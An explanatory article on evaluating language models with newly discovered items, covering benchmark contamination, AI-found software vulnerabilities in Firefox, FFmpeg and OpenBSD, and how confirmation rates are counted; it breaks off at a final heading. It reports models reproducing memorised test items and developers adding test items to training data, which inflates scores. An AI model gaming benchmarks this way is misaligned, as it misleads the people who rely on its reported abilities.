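# AI Discoveries as Test Items: Evaluating Models on New Vulnerabilities and Proofs, and What It Costs to Check Them

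## What counts as a test item that a model discovers

Researchers usually measure a language model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions whose answers the makers of the test already know. A program or a person compares the model's answers with the answer key, and the result is a percentage. In computer security and mathematics, researchers now also run evaluations that have no answer key. They ask a model to find a security flaw that nobody has reported, or to prove a statement that nobody has proved. A test item that exists only once the model reports something is a *discovered item*. The finding is a *candidate* when the model reports it, and becomes a *confirmed finding* once a named checker (a program, an outside expert or the people who maintain the software) accepts it under a stated definition.

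Discovered items appeal to evaluators because a model cannot have memorised the answers. But these items have no answer key, so checking a model's answers takes more work.

### Contamination

Language models are trained on a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, where many benchmarks are also published. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions or answers, so its score may reflect memorization.

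*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives a clear example from ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers gave the model five solved examples and one algebra question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. The model answered the question, then wrote out the test's next questions in order, with their options and correct answers, none of which had appeared in its input. It did the same on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and even reproduced a typing error ("examble") from the original.

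The model scored 100 on HumanEval. The researchers found that it could write out 96.3% of the problems along with their reference solutions, and when they marked all of those wrong, the score fell to 3.66. The model's programming ability lies somewhere between what the two scores suggest, but the benchmark can't be used to narrow the range. The lower score is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of the memorised problems unaided, while the score of 100 is little evidence of how well it programs. Across 20 benchmarks, the same correction lowered the model's score from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among four models. Two of the other models lost less than 1.5 points each.

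Verbatim copies of test items in training data are the easiest leaks to catch. Filters that look for matching strings miss paraphrases and near-duplicates. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists other ways test items get into training data, including blog posts and teaching materials that retell the questions, and developers who add the items on purpose. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers deliberately mixed test items into training data. Larger models, and models trained on the items more times, gained more from the leak.

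A fixed answer key can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is about a benchmark of 500 real repair tasks from public software projects. Every leading model OpenAI tested had apparently seen at least some of the tasks before, since it could reproduce the original human-written fix or exact details of the task text. OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. A model's score could therefore be too high because it remembered answers, or too low because the tests were faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated from another audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken.

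### Secret questions and recent questions

Evaluators usually try to prevent contamination through secrecy or timing. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred mathematics problems, relies on secrecy, as does First Proof, whose makers drew ten questions from their own unpublished research. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) object that private problems and expert grading make results hard for outsiders to reproduce. Secrecy is also expensive, since experts must write every question from scratch, and a question becomes a little less secret once an evaluator sends it to a company's model.

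An evaluator can also use public questions, but only ones newer than the model's training data. N-Day-Bench, from Winfunc Research, does this with N-days, which are security flaws that have been public for some number of days. According to the blog AI Beat, the benchmark's April 2026 run scanned 1,000 public security advisories, kept 47, and gave five models the same tools and context. GPT-5.4 came first with 83.93 and Gemini 3.1 Pro last with 68.50. If each flaw carries equal weight, one flaw is worth about two points, so GPT-5.4's lead of 3.8 points over the runner-up, GLM-5.1, is roughly two flaws. The run included no flawless code, so it could not measure how often a model raises a false alarm.

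*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) took the same precaution by using 21 Windows flaws from January and February 2026, after the training data of every model tested had ended. It is easy to get the dates wrong, as the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found when it examined EVMBench, a benchmark of 120 flaws from 40 software audits. EVMBench appeared in February 2026, but most of its audits date from 2024 and 2025, and some of the best-performing models had training data reaching to May or August 2025. Its makers had switched off web access during the test, which stops a model from looking up an answer but not from using one it has already learned.

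With secret questions and with recent ones, somebody holds the answers. With a discovered item nobody does, so there is nothing to leak.

### The argument for discovered items

In April 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued for testing models on new vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that their new model scored close to the maximum on the company's security benchmarks. Tests built on known flaws also could not distinguish a model that found a flaw from one that remembered it. When the team tested the model on known flaws in the Linux operating system, the model cited published walkthroughs in a few cases.

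The team therefore turned to zero-day vulnerabilities, which are security flaws unknown to the software's maintainers, and its search produced thousands of candidates. If nobody knew of a flaw, the training data could not have described it, so a model that reports the flaw must have found it. The team writes that such a discovery "must be genuine". The test also helps maintainers, who can then fix the flaw.

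Wang and colleagues reason the same way about HorizonMath, their set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. They argue that the solutions are unknown and so appear in no training corpus, and that a correct one would signal real reasoning ability. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied an earlier version of this idea to 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Without known answers, the team had to build validators from language models, which were meant to reject wrong answers, not to establish right ones. The best model got past the validators on 15% of the questions, and people still had to examine the answers that passed.

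If nobody knew of a vulnerability or proof before a model found it, the model can't have memorised it. But it is hard to establish that nobody knew, and people infer too much from the absence of memorisation.

Someone has to check the claim that nobody already knew of a finding. A flaw unknown to a program's maintainers can already be described in an old forum post. A problem can be listed as open because the person who keeps the list missed the solution. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) mentions one "open" problem that turned out to be a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection question. A novelty check, the search for whether a correct finding was already known or reported, can turn up an earlier source but can never prove that none exists. A model could also look up answers during the test, which Carlini and colleagues prevented by running the model on a system cut off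 from the internet.

Even if the answer to a test item was absent from the training data, similar flaws, proof techniques and partial results may have been present. One of Anthropic's showcase findings, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, set off a dispute on this point. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a hostile blog post, traces the code to a common ancestor from 2000. By the post's account, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) fixed its own copy in 2007, and FreeBSD adopted the code in 2008 without the fix. These dates suggest that a fix for a related program was available to learn from, but they don't establish the post's conclusion that the model merely retrieved the flaw. Still, when two programs share code, the absence of one program's flaw from the training data may mean little.

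Reading the model's reasoning does not settle such cases either. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) searched their model's reasoning logs for copied solutions and found none, but they could not rule out that the model had absorbed a solution indirectly in training, a danger they call "subconscious plagiarism".

Carlini and colleagues grant that their model combines well-understood building blocks, but point out that most human experts do too. The research organisation Epoch AI distinguishes two ways of relying on prior knowledge in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, its collection of unsolved problems for models. If an overlooked result already contained most of the solution, solving the problem is much weaker evidence of new ability. If the model adapted known results in a new way, Epoch AI does not discount the solution, because much of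 mathematics proceeds like that. This distinction seems right, but it makes novelty a matter of degree. A confirmed, truly new item rules out recall of the answer, but experts still have to judge case by case how far the model had to go beyond what it had read.

### Four questions for the checker

Unlike a benchmark answer, which only has to be checked against a key, a discovered item requires four judgments, often from different people: whether it is correct, whether it is new, whether it meets the definition, and how important it is.

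Sometimes a program can check whether a finding is correct without human judgement. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how software handles memory, partly because an existing tool reliably detects them. In mathematics, a program can test a concrete object such as a graph or a polynomial. What counts as correct depends on the checker. The HorizonMath checker accepts a proposed formula if it agrees with a reference value to 20 digits, or to as many as the reference has, and Wang and colleagues regard such a formula as a high-confidence conjecture until someone proves it.

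None of these tools helps determine whether a discovery is new. Feng and colleagues found it harder to find out whether a solution was already in the literature than to verify the mathematics.

The definition matters most in security. A bug is any mistake that makes a program misbehave, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), on daniel.haxx.se, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, writes that AI scans had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes. That is a count of bugs, not vulnerabilities. Maintainers decide which bugs are vulnerabilities by using a threat model, a description of the attacks the software is supposed to withstand. Mathematicians face a related difficulty when a proof is valid but answers a misreading of the problem.

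Importance depends more on judgment than the other verdicts do. In security, it is normally rated as severity after a vulnerability is found. Carlini and colleagues had a final copy of the model judge whether each report was "real and interesting", which combines correctness and importance in one prompt. Epoch AI had mathematicians rate each problem in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough", which makes it harder to exaggerate a result's importance once a model has produced it.

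A finding can be correct without being new or without the maintainers considering it a vulnerability. On its public dashboard of reported flaws, Anthropic (2026) counts a finding as a true positive when an outside security firm judges it real, even if someone had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

### True-positive rate and recall

The number of discoveries credited to a model depends on who checks them, as an invented example shows. A model reports 20 candidates in one program. A security firm has time to examine ten and confirms eight as real bugs. The maintainers accept five of the eight as vulnerabilities, then find that they already knew about one.

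| Confirmed as | By whom | Confirmed, of 10 checked | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug | Security firm | 8 | 80% |
| Vulnerability | Maintainers | 5 | 50% |
| New vulnerability | Maintainers | 4 | 40% |

The true-positive rate is the number of confirmed findings divided by the number of candidates checked. Candidates that a checker rejects are false positives. Anthropic's dashboard uses "true positive rate" in this sense, but statisticians call this quantity precision and often use "true positive rate" to mean recall. All three percentages in the table accurately describe one model's work, so a rate means little until its author states who confirmed the findings and what they confirmed them as. The rates exclude the ten unchecked candidates. If the firm checked the most promising reports first, a smaller share of those ten will probably be confirmed.

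Recall is the share of all existing errors or solutions that the model found. The model found five vulnerabilities in the invented program, so recall is 31% if the program contains 16 and 1% if it contains 500. Nobody has a complete list of the program's flaws, so recall can't be calculated. N-Day-Bench has 47 known flaws against which recall can be calculated, but its April run did not measure false positives. Testers can also plant errors in a program and compute recall for those, though the figure may not hold for errors that arose naturally. Open problems can be counted, but Epoch AI warns that some may have no solution in the form requested, so the count may exceed the number of solutions that exist.

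A true-positive rate is easy to inflate if recall isn't also measured, because a model can score 100% by reporting only the flaw it is surest of.

### Why an item works only once

Evaluators cannot keep reusing a discovered flaw as a test item, because they would have to keep it secret, which would leave the software's users exposed. Carlini and colleagues promised to release the documents behind their withheld findings no later than 135 days after reporting each one. The fix, the advisory and the commentary then become public text, which developers use to train later models. Mathematicians routinely publish proofs, which end up in training data in the same way. Epoch AI therefore removes solved problems from its collection, and accepts that the collection will not produce a score for comparing models.

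A published flaw can still serve as a recent question, as in N-Day-Bench, for any model whose training data ended before publication, but each new release leaves fewer such models in use. An evaluator also cannot simply repeat the original search with a newer model. The maintainers may have fixed the flaws that the first model found, and if the evaluator uses the old version of the software instead, the newer model's training data may include reports of them.

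## Memory-safety bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. The company at first gave it only to selected firms and open-source developers because of the model's skill at computer security. Carlini and colleagues published their evaluation of it the same day. Most of the software flaws they describe are memory-safety errors.

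### From known flaws to unknown ones

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late 2025 Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, a benchmark in which a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test, so they collected past vulnerabilities in the web browser Firefox and had the next model, Opus 4.6, try to reproduce them in old versions of the code. It reproduced a high percentage of them, but the researchers could not tell how far to trust this result because some of the old flaws may have been in the training data. They then had the model look for unknown flaws in the current version of Firefox.

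Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on Anthropic's other security benchmarks too, so Carlini and colleagues again turned to unknown flaws. They ran the model in an isolated container with the software and its source code, and gave it a short prompt to find a vulnerability. It ended each run by either stating that it had found none or writing a report with an input that reproduced the fault. Many runs went on in parallel, each starting from a different file to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times. A copy of the same model then screened the reports, so a serious bug that it mistook for a trivial one would have been discarded before any person saw it.

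### What a crash detector confirms

A running program reserves blocks of memory for its data. In C and C++, the languages used to write most operating systems and browsers, nothing automatically stops a program from reading or writing past the end of a block, or from using a block after releasing it. These are called memory-safety errors. They can stay hidden for years because, in an ordinary run, the program may read a stray value and keep running.

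AddressSanitizer detects such errors. Developers use it to build a test version of their program with an extra check before each read and write. The tool puts a forbidden zone around every block of memory and treats returned blocks as forbidden for a while. If the program touches forbidden memory, the tool halts it and prints the place and type of the error. A checker can run the input from a model's report and see whether the tool halts the program, without having to judge the model's explanation.

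Carlini and colleagues write that crash detectors "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". That is fair for the candidates a detector accepts, since a halt shows that the error happened, but less so for those it doesn't accept. A stray write can jump over the forbidden zone and land in another valid block of memory, and some errors appear only when two parts of a program happen to run in a particular order. A crash detector therefore keeps the true-positive rate high, because it almost never accepts a false bug, but it can miss real ones, which lowers recall.

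Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* shows the benefit of running tests. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities by reading the code, but got too many false positives to scale up. In its newer system, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug, and the system can dismiss any it cannot reproduce. The models also improved a great deal in between, so the better results are not due to the test cases alone.

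Carlini and colleagues give four reasons for choosing memory-safety bugs, roughly in order of priority. First, critical software depends on languages that permit these errors. Second, experts have audited this software so often that the remaining bugs must be hard to find, which makes finding them a good test of ability. Third, the bugs are easy to check. Fourth, the team has long experience with such errors, which let them validate findings faster.

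The age of a bug is weak evidence of how much skill it took to find. A bug can survive for decades because it is subtle, or because nobody looked at that part of the code. Carlini and colleagues observe that a model can search nearly every important file, including those that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them.

### The 112 Firefox reports

Carlini and colleagues support their claim about checking by citing the earlier model, Opus 4.6, whose 112 bug reports on Firefox were all true positives.

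Ben Asher and colleagues write that Opus 4.6 reported its first memory error after twenty minutes. One researcher validated it on a separate machine, two more did the same, and the team filed a report with Mozilla. By then the model had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without validating each item, even if they were unsure whether a crash mattered for security. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files in all.

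Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* divides the results differently. Mozilla counted 22 security-sensitive bugs and gave them 22 entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It rated 14 of these bugs high severity. It did not class the other 90 bugs as security-sensitive.

| What Mozilla confirmed | Reports | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Real bug | 112 | 100% |
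| Security vulnerability | 22 | 20% |
| High-severity vulnerability | 14 | 12.5% |

Mozilla had asked for every crash, so the 20% isn't a fair measure of how accurately the model recognises vulnerabilities. The 100% isn't a rate for vulnerabilities either, because some of the less serious reports were assertion failures. In an assertion failure, a check that Firefox's developers wrote into the code stops the program because one of their assumptions has proved false. Mozilla notes that these failures overlap with what it usually finds by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of unexpected inputs until it crashes. It also says the model found kinds of logic error that fuzzing had not uncovered.

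Carlini and colleagues make a similar claim about Mythos Preview's findings in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library. They checked the findings with AddressSanitizer and had not yet found a false positive.

### What the detector leaves open

A crash is poor evidence that a bug is severe. One of the memory errors found in FFmpeg began with a mistake in 2003 and had been a vulnerability for 16 years. Fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it, but Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

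An error can also be real but out of an attacker's reach. Firefox handles the content of websites in a restricted process, called a sandbox, to protect the rest of the computer. Several of the bugs Mozilla has published endanger users only if an attacker has already taken over the sandboxed process through another flaw. When the model tests for a bug of this kind, Mozilla lets it change Firefox's source code, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. Mozilla has good reason to count these bugs, since the sandbox exists to contain such an attacker, and Mozilla's reward scheme for outside researchers has similar rules.

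For novelty, Mozilla had to build a separate step that compares each finding with the issues it already knew about.

The detector cannot catch logic errors, in which the code does something its developers did not intend, such as letting a person log in without a password. The program never accesses forbidden memory, so there is no crash to detect. Carlini and colleagues report many such errors, including some in cryptography libraries, and acknowledge that their near-perfect method of validation does not work for them. Someone has to work out what the software was meant to do and compare that with what it does. The clean record on Firefox and FFmpeg therefore cannot be used to estimate how many false positives a search for logic errors would produce.

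### The check of 198 severity ratings

A crash doesn't show how severe a bug is, so Anthropic paid security professionals to review reports by hand before sending them to maintainers. In the 198 reports reviewed, the contractors' severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues infer that if the same held for the remaining findings, they would have over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

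The 198 reports were probably not a random sample, because Carlini and colleagues say they triage every bug and send the most severe ones to the contractors. This selection can make agreement look better than it is. If 176 of the 198 bugs really were critical, a program that labeled every report "critical" would also agree with the contractors 89% of the time. To find out whether the model can tell severe bugs from mild ones, the contractors would also have to review reports that it rated low, some of which may describe serious bugs. If the contractors saw the model's rating before they settled on their own, that could also have increased agreement.

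Mythos Preview's severity ratings were less accurate in a larger check. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, accepted 90.6% as real but only 62.4% as high or critical, which is 69% of the real ones. That share would have been at least 89% if the exact agreement from April had held. The April figure evidently did not carry over to the larger set, as the forecast of thousands of severe vulnerabilities had assumed it would.

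### What the search cost

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for a total of under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The run that found it cost under $50, a figure the team says "only makes sense with full hindsight".

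Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so anyone who wanted the flaw had to pay for the other runs too. The cost of the successful run is therefore a bad estimate of the cost of finding the flaw. If each run costs *c* and finds a particular flaw with probability *p*, the expected cost of running until the first success is *c*/*p*. If *c* is $20 and *p* is one in a thousand, the expected cost is $20,000.

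This is a simplification, because the runs started from different files and did not all have the same chance of finding the flaw. A single success also gives only a rough estimate of *p*. Even if the true probability is one in a thousand, another thousand independent runs would miss the flaw about 37% of the time. An evaluator who repeated the search with a second model and did not find the flaw could not conclude that the second model was worse.

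The $20,000 also paid for the other findings. If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding cost about $500. The team spent roughly $10,000 on several hundred runs on FFmpeg and found several important vulnerabilities besides the old one. These sums cover running the search but not the time of contractors and maintainers.

### Mozilla's count of 271

Mozilla tried an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox and announced in April 2026 that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had identified. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called the number extraordinary. In a more detailed post two weeks later, Mozilla usually called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities, and listed 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. Mozilla defines a low-severity bug as one that is annoying but far from harming the user, such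 as a crash with no further consequences.

Mozilla's security advisories give different numbers for Firefox 150 because, as Mozilla explained, it groups bugs reported by its own staff under shared CVE entries. Firefox 150 had three of these entries, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total is 316 rather than 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found by other means. Over the whole of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs. Besides the 271, outside reporters contributed 41 and Mozilla found another 111 itself. Roughly a third of those 111 were found with Mythos Preview but fixed in other releases, a third were found with other models, and a third with methods such as fuzzing.

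Mozilla rated 180 of the bugs high-severity, generally without building attacks to check whether they could be exploited. It gives a bug this rating when AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error, and assumes that an attacker who tried hard enough could exploit it. This is a sensible policy for a browser maker, since it lowers the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug and leaves more time for fixing bugs. But because the rating depends largely on AddressSanitizer's output, it isn't an independent judgement of how much harm a bug could do. Mozilla also says that a single bug with this rating is usually not enough to compromise Firefox.

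The count covers bugs that Mozilla fixed. A true-positive rate would also require the number of candidates that its engineers rejected.

Anthropic points out that 271 is over ten times what Mozilla found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Much of that increase may well be due to the stronger model, but the search method also changed. Anthropic's staff ran the first search over two weeks. For the second, Mozilla used a system its engineers had built on their existing fuzzing infrastructure and already tuned with Opus 4.6. Mozilla attributes the improvement to both better models and better techniques for using them, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

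### Unknown flaws in later evaluations

Developers kept using fixed benchmarks after April. Anthropic supported the development of two new ones, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, so that researchers could track how well models turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. But ExploitBench soon became saturated, as earlier benchmarks had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model had scored 100% on it by September 1.

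OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine, that became public between June and August 2026. The test was meant to use known flaws, but during it Astra also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which OpenAI began reporting to the maintainers.

OpenAI also had experts lead a search for unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system with strong built-in defences. Astra found several and turned them into working attacks. Partly because of these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. One of the two alternative conditions for that level is the ability to find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems without human help. Discovered items are better suited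 to testing for a threshold like this than to ranking models, because a few confirmed findings can show that a model has an ability even if nobody knows how many flaws it missed. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, again has a separate section on evaluations relevant to the Critical level.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists ExploitBench, ExploitGym and Firefox 147 among its cyber evaluations. Carlini and colleagues described the Firefox 147 test in April as using flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in that version of the browser and that Mozilla fixed in the next. These discoveries had therefore become a fixed benchmark, and the fixes were public. OSS-Fuzz, also on the list, grades a model on the worst crash it can cause in a large set of open-source projects,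 so it does not depend on a list of known flaws.

Some outside testers measure whether a model can achieve a security objective instead of counting the flaws it finds. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which gives a model an objective on real software or hardware with no planted vulnerabilities. The model may succeed by using a new flaw or, in some challenges, a known one. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited multiple zero-days during the challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved. Testers can compare models that reach the same objective through different flaws, but success alone is not evidence that a model discovered a new flaw.

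The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its Zero Energy test on the same principle. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network whose design had passed a security review. The testers had deliberately planted no way in, but both models found one.

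## Anthropic's public ledger of reported vulnerabilities

Anthropic limited the early release of Mythos Preview to participants in Project Glasswing, who use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws partners find in their own software and quietly fix do not appear in Anthropic's public record.

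Anthropic itself also searches open-source software, and this part of the project is easier to follow. Since May 22, the company has published a dashboard with the number of findings at each stage from discovery to repair, and a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report to maintainers.

### From candidate to patch

The dashboard of November 2, 2026 gives these counts:

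| Stage | Findings | Who decides | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude models | Each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms | Candidates that a firm has examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Outside security firms | Real bugs, including known ones |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Anthropic and the firms | Confirmed bugs sent to maintainers |
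| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | Anthropic, sometimes at a maintainer's request | Candidates sent to maintainers |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers | Reports that received a reply |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers | Reported flaws with a released fix |

Anthropic either sends a candidate finding straight to the maintainer or has one of six security firms first reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a real bug, rate its severity and write a report. In May Anthropic labelled all the direct reports as sent at the maintainers' request, but by November it described such requests as only one of the reasons for sending reports directly. Together, the two routes produced 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Of these reports, 63% had no outside review, and Anthropic warns that these may contain false positives.

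Confirmed findings also pile up before anyone reports them. The firms had confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic had reported after review. Some of these were probably bugs the maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Even more candidates are waiting for review. From May 22 to November 2, the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day while the models produced about 91.

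An acknowledgement only means that a maintainer replied, perhaps to reject the report. A patch is stronger evidence, because a maintainer who writes a fix has accepted that something was wrong. However, maintainers also fix bugs that they do not consider vulnerabilities. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of confirmed findings, though a lagging one.

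The 629 patches are 12% of the reports and under 2% of the candidates. Neither percentage measures the model's accuracy, since most candidates never reached a maintainer and many reports were recent. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs reported to them, and Anthropic gave three reasons why the number was not higher. Most reports were less than 90 days old, the period its policy then allowed before publication. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has Claude search for the fixes and probably misses some. Maintainers were also overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the first reason no longer applied to flaws reported in the spring that were still open.

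### What the 94.2% covers

The dashboard's true-positive rate is 94.2% (6,009 of 6,376). It counts every bug that the outside firms judge real, including known bugs and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker can't normally reach the code. Anthropic's reason for including these is that the firms give their verdicts before the maintainers see the reports. That is a fair reason, but the rate is not evidence that 94.2% of the findings were new or worth fixing.

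The rate also covers only 17% of the candidates, as Cornelißen notes. It excludes the 3,225 findings that Anthropic reported without outside review, so a maintainer who receives one of them can't assume it has a 94.2% chance of being real.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the counts from an August snapshot, which make it possible to follow the rate over time:

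| Snapshot (2026) | Reviewed | Confirmed | Rejected | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 174 | 90.8% |
| August 26 | 5,008 | 4,576 | 432 | 91.4% |
| November 2 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 367 | 94.2% |

Between August and November, the number of reviewed findings rose by 1,368, but the number rejected fell by 65. More reviewing can't reduce the number of rejections, so somebody must have reversed earlier verdicts or removed rejected findings from the count. If all 432 rejections from August had stood, the rate would have been at most 93.2%, even if every new finding had been confirmed. At least part of the increase therefore came from changes to old records, not from more accurate findings. The changes may be proper, since Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can wrongly confirm or wrongly reject findings, but it doesn't explain them in its notes on the November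 update.

### Estimating the unreviewed findings

In May, Anthropic used the reviewed findings to estimate how many severe flaws its model had found in open-source software. The model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 candidates high or critical. Reviewers had examined 1,752 of these, judged 1,587 to be real, and agreed that 1,094 were high or critical. If the remaining candidates fared equally well, the total would be

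6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873,

which Anthropic described as nearly 3,900. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of these. The other 2,779 or so were a forecast about 4,450 candidates that nobody had yet reviewed.

A reviewed sample can represent the rest if the reviewers choose it at random, or at least without regard to anything related to the verdicts. If the 1,752 findings had been a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would put the total between about 3,750 and 3,990, so chance is a minor problem with a sample this large. How Anthropic chose the findings could matter far more, and a larger sample does not correct for a biased choice.

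Reviewers favored candidates that the model had rated high or critical. These made up about 92% of the findings reviewed by May, but only 27% of all candidates. Reviewers had examined only about 150 of the 16,817 candidates rated medium or low, so applying the true-positive rate to all 23,019 candidates would rely on almost no evidence about most of them. Anthropic extrapolated only to other candidates that the model had rated high or critical.

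Even within that group, the order of review can distort the estimate. If reviewers started with the findings the model rated critical, a rate calculated from those would tend to be too high for the rest. A critical finding lowered by one level still counts towards the total as high, while a high finding lowered by one level drops out. The same could happen if reviewers began with the bugs that are easiest to reproduce, such as those that trip a crash detector. Anthropic did not explain in its update how it chose the 1,752.

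The estimate depends heavily on the unreviewed findings:

| Share of the 4,450 that reviewers would confirm as high or critical | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| 62.4% (as in the reviewed sample) | 3,873 |
| 50% | 3,319 |
| 40% | 2,874 |
| 30% | 2,429 |

The estimate may also undercount severe flaws, because it leaves out any that the model rated medium or low.

The August snapshot partly tests the forecast of thousands of severe flaws. After May the firms reviewed another 3,108 findings and confirmed 2,850 of them (91.7%) as real, assuming the earlier verdicts stood. That is slightly above the 90.8% in the first batch, so the early reviews were a good guide to whether later findings would be real. These results are compatible with the forecast, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the findings were severe, and the firms may have continued to choose the most serious-looking reports.

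### How severe the model, the firms and the maintainers think the bugs are

The dashboard compares the severity that Claude first gave a finding with the rating of the firm that reviewed it. The comparison in November covered 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
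| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly in 88.0% of cases and are within one level in 97.9%, almost the same as for the 198 reports in April. But the firms agreed with only 170 (56%) of Claude's 302 critical ratings. Claude's rating was higher in three quarters of all disagreements.

The comparison also leaves out many of the findings that Claude overrated. By May, reviewers had lowered 493 real findings from high or critical to medium or low, but the November table contains only 57 such cases, so most of the 493 must be missing from it. The likely reason is that the comparison covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to high and critical ones. A finding that a firm lowers to medium is therefore less likely to enter the ledger. An agreement rate calculated after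 this selection can't be applied to the unreviewed candidates.

Maintainers disagree with Claude more often than the firms do. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has reviewed the ledger several times. Its September 8 review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), looked at the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

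Anthropic says that maintainers often have their own rules for severity, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. One project may call a flaw critical that another would call low. This is plausible, and it means some disagreements over severity are not mistakes about how the code behaves. But a maintainer's rules reflect how people use the software and which attacks it has to withstand, which largely determine how much harm a flaw can do. A rating made without that knowledge is useful for deciding what to review first, but it is weak evidence of how many dangerous flaws a model has found.

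The maintainers' figures have their own selection problem. A maintainer usually gives a severity rating by publishing an advisory, so the comparison omits reports that maintainers rejected or have not yet dealt with. Garrity also objected, in the June 9 review *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, that the ledger lacks the component scores of CVSS, the standard system for calculating severity from features such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell which of Claude's assumptions the maintainers rejected.

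### What a fingerprint of a hidden report proves

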